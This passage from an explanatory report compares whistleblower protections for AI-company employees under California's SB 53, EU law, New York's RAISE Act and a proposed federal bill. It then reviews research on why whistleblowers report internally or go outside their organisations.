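Many serious harms therefore fall outside the definition. If a chatbot contributed to 100 suicides in separate conversations over a year, the deaths would not count as a single incident. LawAI also reads the second condition as excluding cyberattacks of any size that a person directs the model to carry out.

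A covered employee may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with power to investigate or correct the problem. The report is exempt from public records requests, but the attorney general may pass it to the legislature, the governor or other agencies. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised summary of such reports every year. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when an employee warns of a danger that breaks no law. The same problem limited what the FTC could do with Shane Jones's letter.

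### The anonymous channel and the court order

SB 53 also requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for these concerns. The company must update the reporting employee every month on its investigation and any action it has taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom the employee has accused.

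Jones would have benefited at Microsoft from a legal duty to keep replying to him. But that duty covers only catastrophic risks and violations of SB 53. Even now it would not apply to most of what he found, because sexualized pictures are not a catastrophic risk.

LawAI points out that SB 53 lets employees use the anonymous channel if they have a good-faith belief, but bans retaliation only if they have reasonable cause. Someone who reports an honest but poorly supported suspicion, even through the anonymous channel, may therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes them.

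An employee who does qualify can ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues. The judge must consider whether the company's action would frighten other employees into silence, and an appeal does not suspend the order. A quick order could matter more than money to someone dismissed shortly before a launch, because it might return them to work while they could still influence the decision. Kim's suit came too late to affect the models he had worked on. A company could oppose such an order by arguing that it dismissed the employee for an unrelated reason.

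SB 53 also bars frontier developers from signing contracts that prevent covered employees from making protected reports. A new version of OpenAI's old exit agreement could not lawfully stop a former safety tester from telling the attorney general what they knew. The ban does not cover contracts that only restrict criticism in the press.

### Did late amendments weaken SB 53?

Earlier drafts of the bill would have protected far more people. The San Francisco Public Press found that legislators replaced dozens of lines between 2 and 5 September 2025, shortly before the final vote. Before those changes, any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer could have qualified as a whistleblower. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the changes included removing contractors and cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.

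The amendments went against advice the state had commissioned. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) had recommended clear whistleblower protections to help reveal more about what developers do. According to the Public Press, the experts wanted the protections to cover contractors and third parties. The Signals Network, a group that supports whistleblowers, had backed an early draft and called the narrower version concerning.

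Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the compromise. He said that protecting too many people would lead to more unfair use of the protections against companies, and that legislators also had to take developers' trade secrets seriously. Letting more people hand over a company's documents does carry some risk, but SB 53 protects reports to officials and managers, not to newspapers, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets before passing a report on. A contractor who writes confidentially to the attorney general threatens a company's secrets much less than one who leaks. Gandhi's argument is therefore a better reason to restrict who may receive a report than to exclude the contractors who test the models.

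SB 53 lets a covered employee report a danger from a "foreseeable and material risk", which by definition has not yet caused the harm. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, told the Public Press that he thought protection applied before or after harm, and this wording supports him. The paper went too far when it wrote that, apart from predicted catastrophes, the law protects employees only after a safety problem has caused injury or death. Its comparison with other laws also lists reports made before any harm as "not protected". Most "critical safety incidents" involve actual harm, but that term mainly determines which employees are covered and what companies must report.

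The critics have a stronger point about the threshold. Tracy Rosenberg of the privacy group Oakland Privacy said an employee would need a crystal ball to prove how much damage a risk would cause. The employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof, but estimating whether a new kind of accident would injure 40 people or 60 is still close to guesswork. LawAI observes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not be enough, and considers such a threshold unprecedented in whistleblower law. An employee who is unsure whether a danger meets the threshold may well say nothing.

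### The European Union

In November 2025 the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises the largest general-purpose models, opened an online tool for whistleblowers. People who work for or with a developer can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. They can write in any official EU language, stay anonymous and receive questions and replies through a secure inbox.

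The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of many EU rules, but it has covered the AI Act only since 2 August 2026. Anyone who used the tool before then could rely on the directive only if the same facts also breached rules it already covered, such as those on product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

The EU directive protects more kinds of people than California law. The EU appendix to OpenAI's policy lists former employees, job applicants, contractors, suppliers, shareholders and people who help a whistleblower. They may go to an authority without telling the company first. The report must concern a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers, so not every warning about danger is protected. Member states apply the directive through their own laws, and an employee in San Francisco cannot count on those laws to protect their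 job, even if the model is sold in Europe.

European law also protects some disclosures to the press. An employee may go public after reporting to an authority, with or without an earlier internal report, if nobody takes appropriate action in time. The limit is usually three months, but an authority may take up to six in justified cases. An employee may go public immediately if they reasonably believe that the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, that reporting to an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that the authority would be unlikely to deal with the breach properly, for example because someone might conceal or destroy the evidence.

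Three months is too long for someone who objects to a launch two weeks away. That person would have to rely on one of the grounds for going public immediately, and could find out only in court whether it applied.

### New York and Congress

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's frontier AI law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. New York protects whistleblowers through its existing employment law, which covers reports of activities that an employee reasonably believes pose "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". The activities need not be illegal. LawAI notes that a danger to a single person can be enough and that the law covers some contractors. Employees may report to a supervisor or a public body, but they must usually try to tell their employer before going to a public body. They can skip that step in some cases, such as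 when they reasonably believe that a supervisor already knows and will not act.

An AI employee who raises a safety concern about lawful conduct is often better protected in New York than in California, where most large American AI developers are based.

A federal law could remove that difference. Senator Grassley and five colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. It would protect people, including contractors, who report a security flaw or safety failure to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. The bill went to the Senate's health, education and labour committee, and 22 groups later wrote to the committee's chairman in support, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support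 Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*.

The committee had still not advanced the bill by June 2026. In August, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) urged legislators to broaden the proposals before them. The bill had not become law by early December. Bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it if it does not pass by early January 2027.

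### Three facts under these rules

Suppose three employees work in California in December 2026. One finds that an image generator draws sexualized women when a user types "car accident". Another has one week to test a frontier model for catastrophic risks. The third learns that a manager has skipped a mandatory test. The table shows the likely position of each employee under the California laws, and that of a colleague in the EU who learned the same fact.

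| What the employee learns | Report to a manager, the attorney general or a federal agency in California | Report to a legislator in California | Report to an EU or national authority by a colleague in the EU | Disclosure to the press |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful images from a harmless prompt | Protected if the employee reasonably suspects a violation, such as misleading advertising | Doubtful outside a formal inquiry | Protected if the images or advertising may breach EU rules | California: no. EU: only under the directive's conditions |
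| One week of catastrophic-risk testing | Protected if the company seems to have broken its framework or misdescribed the tests, or if a covered employee sees a specific catastrophic danger | Doubtful outside a formal inquiry | Protected if the testing may fall short of the AI Act | The same |
| A skipped mandatory test | Protected if US law or the company's SB 53 framework required the test | Doubtful outside a formal inquiry | Protected if EU law required it | The same |

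The pictures are offensive but probably legal, so an employee who reports only that the tool produces them has probably not reported a violation of law. The employee has a stronger claim to protection if the company advertises the tool as safe for children, because misleading consumers can violate federal law and the employee needs only a reasonable belief that it has happened. A report that includes both the advertisement and the picture is therefore more likely to be protected, even if it goes to a manager. SB 53's protection for reporting dangers does not apply, because such a picture is not expected to injure more than 50 people.

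The rushed tests are the hardest case. A short test is not illegal by itself, and OpenAI's 2023 framework set no minimum time. A tester covered by SB 53 could report a specific catastrophic danger, but a tester who had too little time usually doesn't know whether there is one. Such a tester would do better to compare the work with the company's published framework. If the company skipped a promised test, or publicly claimed to have completed one when it had not, any employee could report a violation. An employee in Europe could also argue that a hurried evaluation violates the AI Act, which requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them by methods that reflect the state of the art.

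Whether an employee is protected when reporting a skipped test may depend on which rule they say was broken. Kim's lawyers allege that a manager at xAI tried to avoid testing that EU rules required. California's general whistleblower law covers violations of local, state and federal rules, so a breach of European law alone would probably not qualify. If a large developer had also promised the test in its framework, skipping it would violate SB 53, and an employee in California could safely report that to the attorney general.

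In all three cases, it is unclear whether the law protects disclosures to legislators. California's general law protects information given to a public body that is conducting an inquiry, which may not cover an unprompted letter to one senator. SB 53 allows reports to "a federal authority" but does not define the term. OpenAI's policy expressly permits reports to Congress, so its staff have the company's promise where the law is unclear.

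An employee who also goes to the press can damage an otherwise strong claim. Suppose the third employee reports the skipped test to the attorney general and also sends the file to a reporter. The company cannot lawfully dismiss the employee for the report, but it can argue that it would have dismissed anyone who leaked a confidential file. It would have to prove this with clear and convincing evidence, and a written policy against leaks would help.

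The tester with one week does not have to wait for an internal answer, because Californian law lets an employee write to a manager and the attorney general on the same day. Reporting this way protects the tester better than calling a newspaper would. But although SB 53 provides for fines after a violation, it does not let the attorney general delay a launch until the tests are finished.

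## What does research on whistleblowers say about why people go outside?

Most whistleblowers first try someone inside their organization and turn to someone more independent if that fails. Few seem to approach a manager and an authority at the same time, even where the law allows it. Nearly all the evidence comes from industries other than AI, because researchers have hardly begun to study whistleblowing at AI developers.

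### One attempt after another

*Whistleblowing as a protracted process* (Vandekerckhove and Phillips, 2019) analysed 868 cases from a British whistleblowing advice line. People generally raised a concern inside the organisation two or even three times before going outside, if they went outside at all. They tended to choose a more independent recipient with each attempt. A whistleblower's formal power in the organisation seemed to determine whom they considered worth telling and how the organisation first responded.

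Repeated attempts to raise a concern internally can take longer than the time left before a launch. GPT-4o's testers, for example, had only a week. A tester on that schedule who tries a manager, then a safety team, then a director will probably still be waiting for an answer when the product comes out.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblower cases from start to finish. They drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers kept by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, an American group that works with whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and cover 15 industries, but none comes from today's AI developers. For each case, they used interviews and news reports to fill in 58 fields, such as who received the first report and what the whistleblower stood to lose.

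Some of the results are ranges because the record is incomplete. For example, at least 17 of the 30 people (57%) suffered retaliation, and the figure rises to 67% if the unclear cases also involved retaliation.

| What Beri and Baker found | Share of the 30 cases | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| The first report went outside the organisation | 50% | Concerns that a company settles quietly rarely become famous |
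| The last report went outside | At least 83% | The same |
| The whistleblower suffered retaliation | 57–67% | Retaliation may make a case more newsworthy |
| The whistleblower's career suffered | 43–57% | The same |
| The whistleblower sought anonymity | 13% | Anonymous people are less likely to appear on such lists |
| The motive was at least partly moral | At least 87% | People have an incentive to describe their motives as noble |

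Beri and Baker acknowledge that their sample is small and biased towards famous cases. It also contains only people whose reports had some success, so it cannot show what separates them from people who failed or stayed silent. The researchers tried to reduce this problem by collecting information about colleagues who knew of the wrongdoing and did not report it, but they found too little to publish.

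The figure for first reports is probably too high for ordinary employees. It conflicts with the British study and with data from the SEC's reward programme. According to AIWI's *Call on AI Companies*, three-quarters of SEC award recipients had first tried to deal with the matter internally. AIWI expects AI staff to do the same, because researchers and engineers are used to arguing about problems with colleagues.

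The shift towards outsiders is better supported because it appears in both studies. Shane Jones roughly followed this pattern at Microsoft, although he kept returning to internal channels between his letters to outsiders.

### Why people speak and why they hesitate

Whistleblowers with moral motives often had other motives too. At least a third of the people in Beri and Baker's sample also had a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. To guard against flattering self-descriptions, the researchers compared several accounts of each case and left a field blank when they were unsure. They also cite a study of pharmaceutical whistleblowers who named integrity, justice and altruism as their main reasons, even though they had filed suits that could earn them a share of the money recovered.

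At least 47% of people who eventually reported faced social pressure, at least 43% feared retaliation, and at least 40% doubted that anyone would act on the report. The true figures could be much higher because the sources often did not mention such worries.

Of these reasons, doubt that anyone will act is the most relevant to why people go outside. Someone who fears retaliation may keep quiet or use an anonymous hotline. Someone who expects a manager to do nothing has little reason to use any channel that leads back to that manager, so they must either stay silent or go outside. A company can therefore sincerely forbid retaliation and still have employees go to the press because they have never seen a report change anything.

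AI employees seem to choose anonymity much more often than the people in the historical sample. AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases involving AI safety concerns and published 22 of them. Six involved named people, all of whom had tried internal channels first. The other 16 came from anonymous sources and reached the public through journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI campaigns on the subject and chose the cases itself, so the ratio is only a rough indication.

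Anonymity may also be getting harder to keep. According to AIWI's summary of one of these cases, OpenAI's security team built a version of ChatGPT with access to internal messages, emails and documents. The team compared news stories based on leaks with those records to work out which employees could have known the details. AIWI relied on public sources and did not ask the companies to confirm its accounts. In the historical sample, only four people sought anonymity, and two were later exposed.

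Money could also draw people outside the company. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), written from the employer's side, points out that the Justice Department's reward programme rewards only reports of misconduct the department does not already know about. An employee who tells the company first risks losing the reward if the company reports itself. The law firm thinks the size and visibility of the rewards may make it harder for companies to keep reports internal.

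Large rewards are a real incentive, but the SEC also pays them, and most recipients had still raised their concerns internally first. Rewards would also do little to motivate someone with the typical objection to an AI launch, because the SEC pays 10–30% of the penalty that results from a tip, and a rushed but lawful test produces no penalty. Even people with a violation to report are unlikely to be paid. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in the 2024 financial year and made awards to 47 people.

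### Do internal channels work?

Accounting researchers Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch obtained records from the internal reporting systems of more than 900 American public companies. The subjects of the reports included accounting, harassment, workplace safety and theft. Audit Analytics' *Considering Internal Whistleblower Systems When Evaluating External Risk* gives the total as nearly two million reports, all from NAVEX Global, a company that runs such systems. Stubben and Welch could not see names or the text of the reports, so they measured how actively each company's employees used the system and compared this with the company's later legal trouble.

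Companies with busier systems had less of it. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (2018), the two researchers report the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in use, which is roughly the difference between an average company and a distinctly active one:

| Period after the increase | Pending lawsuits | Total settlements |
|---|---|---|
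| Next year | 3.9% fewer | 8.9% lower |
| Next three years | 6.9% fewer | 20.4% lower |

Audit Analytics adds that government fines were also less frequent. Stubben and Welch's explanation is that every company has problems, and managers who hear about them early can fix them before anyone sues. They also found no evidence that heavy internal reporting is associated with more reports to regulators, which should reassure executives who worry that encouraging complaints will lead more employees to go outside.

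The study does not prove that the reports prevented the lawsuits. Companies that used their reporting systems more were also more profitable, and those with weak governance used them less, so good management could explain why some companies had more reports and fewer lawsuits. The results also may not apply well to AI launches. A manager who learns that someone is stealing laptops knows what to do, but one who learns that a tester wanted another month before launch has to make a difficult judgment and may get it wrong.

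Some hotlines are hard even to reach. For *The Difficulty of Being Good*, Soltes reported four invented cases of misconduct to nearly 250 companies. About one-fifth had obstacles such as a disconnected phone line or an email address that returned the message, according to ProMarket. Even a working line may not resolve a concern. Microsoft's security system answered Jones on the day he wrote and closed his case.

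In an experiment described by strategy+business, company directors also took anonymous complaints less seriously than signed ones. They read a hypothetical complaint about potentially fraudulent accounts, which was either anonymous or signed. Directors who investigated the anonymous version were willing to spend about $24,000 on average, compared with $40,000 for the signed one, and directors were less likely to investigate the anonymous version deeply. University of New Hampshire's *Anonymous Whistle-Blowing Systems Are Often Dysfunctional, New Research Finds* (2010), apparently about the same research, adds that the gap was especially large when the allegation threatened the directors' own reputations.

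The directors had a partial excuse, since an investigator may not be able to ask an anonymous source for missing details. The EU's AI Office has a system that lets the two exchange messages without revealing the source's name. Such a system removes much of that excuse, but it can't make directors more willing to investigate something that embarrasses them.

### What AI employees say

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that 82% of the AI workers in an October 2026 survey by Movchan, a marketing agency, had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because speaking up felt professionally risky. More than half had done so more than once. Asked why, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% cited fear of losing equity.

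The number deserves little weight because Mousicos does not say how many people answered, how Movchan found them or whether any worked for a large developer. The question also covered concerns about capability and accuracy, not just safety, so someone who did not challenge a colleague's optimistic sales figure might have counted. The reasons are more interesting than the total, because OpenAI's old exit terms did put departing critics' equity at risk.

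AIWI has interviewed current and former staff of frontier developers and says many do not know, understand or trust their companies' reporting systems. One said it felt "uncomfortable to inquire about them directly". Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". AIWI does not give the number of interviews, and people who agree to talk to a whistleblowing group are probably more worried than their colleagues. Still, a ban on dismissal would not remove the second person's fear, because employees can rarely prove that they were given dull work or left off an invitation as punishment.

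AIWI and Coventry University are running a better survey, which asks staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta about the barriers to speaking up and the channels they would use. Respondents can remain anonymous and need not name their employer, which should encourage frank answers but will make it hard to compare companies. AIWI plans to publish a report. Until a survey like this has results, nobody outside the companies can say what share of AI employees trust their internal channels.

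### The objections nobody hears about

Public cases are a poor guide to how often internal channels fail. In an invented example, employees of one developer raise 200 objections to launches in a year. The company settles 190, and 3 of the other 10 leak. Newspaper readers see only those three and may conclude that the company ignores its staff, although it settled 95% of the objections.

The 95% figure could also overstate how well the company handles concerns. Suppose that in 40 of the 190 settled cases, the employee accepted a reassurance that was wrong, or gave up after a manager became irritated. The company would then have handled 150 of the 200 cases well, or 75%. Its records might not show the difference, because a case closes in the same way whether the employee was convinced or gave up.

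Leaks are no better for comparing companies. A second developer might also receive 200 objections and leave 40 unsettled, four times as many as the first company, but it would get no bad press if its employees were too frightened to talk to reporters. OpenAI accounts for 6 of AIWI's 16 anonymous cases and xAI for 5. Those companies may have worse internal channels, but reporters may also watch them more closely, or their staff may be more willing to talk.

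A leak can show that a particular failure happened and how. The gap at Microsoft that let Jones's first report go astray would be worth fixing even if the company had handled a thousand other reports correctly.

Companies could supply the missing numbers. AIWI has asked them to publish how many reports they receive, how they resolve them and how many people complain of retaliation. It has also asked for independent audits. OpenAI had not committed to publishing such statistics when Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* covered the campaign. The audits would matter as much as the counts because a company decides when to call an objection settled.

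### The case for and against going outside

An employee rarely sees everything that went into a launch decision, and partial information can turn a defensible decision into a scandal. The anonymous complaints about GPT-4o, for example, sounded worse before a member of the testing team described the team's preparations.

The company usually has the information an employee lacks and can release it, as OpenAI partly did. Companies can also get the facts wrong, as Microsoft first did about its Bing test in India. The risk of giving a misleading account is a good reason for employees to choose a recipient who can demand records, and to admit to reporters what they don't know. It is a weaker reason to stay silent, because then the public has only the company's version.

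Leaks can also damage the internal debate that is supposed to make them unnecessary. If engineers expect to read their messages in a newspaper, they will write down fewer doubts, and managers will invite fewer people to the meetings where they discuss test results. The next tester with a concern then has less evidence and fewer allies. Some of the harm falls on colleagues who did nothing wrong. But a company also damages trust when it uses its own chatbot to hunt for leakers or lets careful reports disappear. If an employee leaks after waiting months for an answer, the company had already damaged that trust.

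Security is a stronger objection when the material would help an attacker or a competitor, but most complaints about launches do not need such details. An employee can report that a test took one week instead of four, or that nobody answered a warning, without explaining how to misuse the product. When the details are essential, a confidential report to an authority is much easier to defend than a leak.

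Some employees may go outside simply to win an argument they lost inside the company. Companies make certain people responsible for launch decisions, and those people can't do their job if every colleague they overrule appeals to the press. Grudges were common even among the celebrated whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample. But a bad motive does not make a report false, and a decision that followed proper procedure can still be indefensible. Meta's rules on romantic chats with children had been approved internally, but the company later disowned them.

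Going public can also help stop a product while it is still in development. Jack Poulson, a Google employee, spent about a month seeking answers inside the company about Dragonfly, a censored search engine it was secretly building for China. He then resigned and spoke out, which AIWI says contributed to the end of the project. People outside Google had a legitimate interest in whether the company should build the product at all. They have much less interest in a dispute over which of two adequate tests to run.

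The employee has to tell these situations apart, often alone and under stress. In the pharmaceutical study that Beri and Baker cite, 13 of 26 whistleblowers reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia. Beri and Baker therefore suggest that a future government office for AI whistleblowers include advisers who could tell employees whether they have reasonable cause to believe someone has broken the rules. A tester who was unsure whether a rushed evaluation broke the rules or was just a decision they disagreed with could ask an adviser before contacting a reporter.
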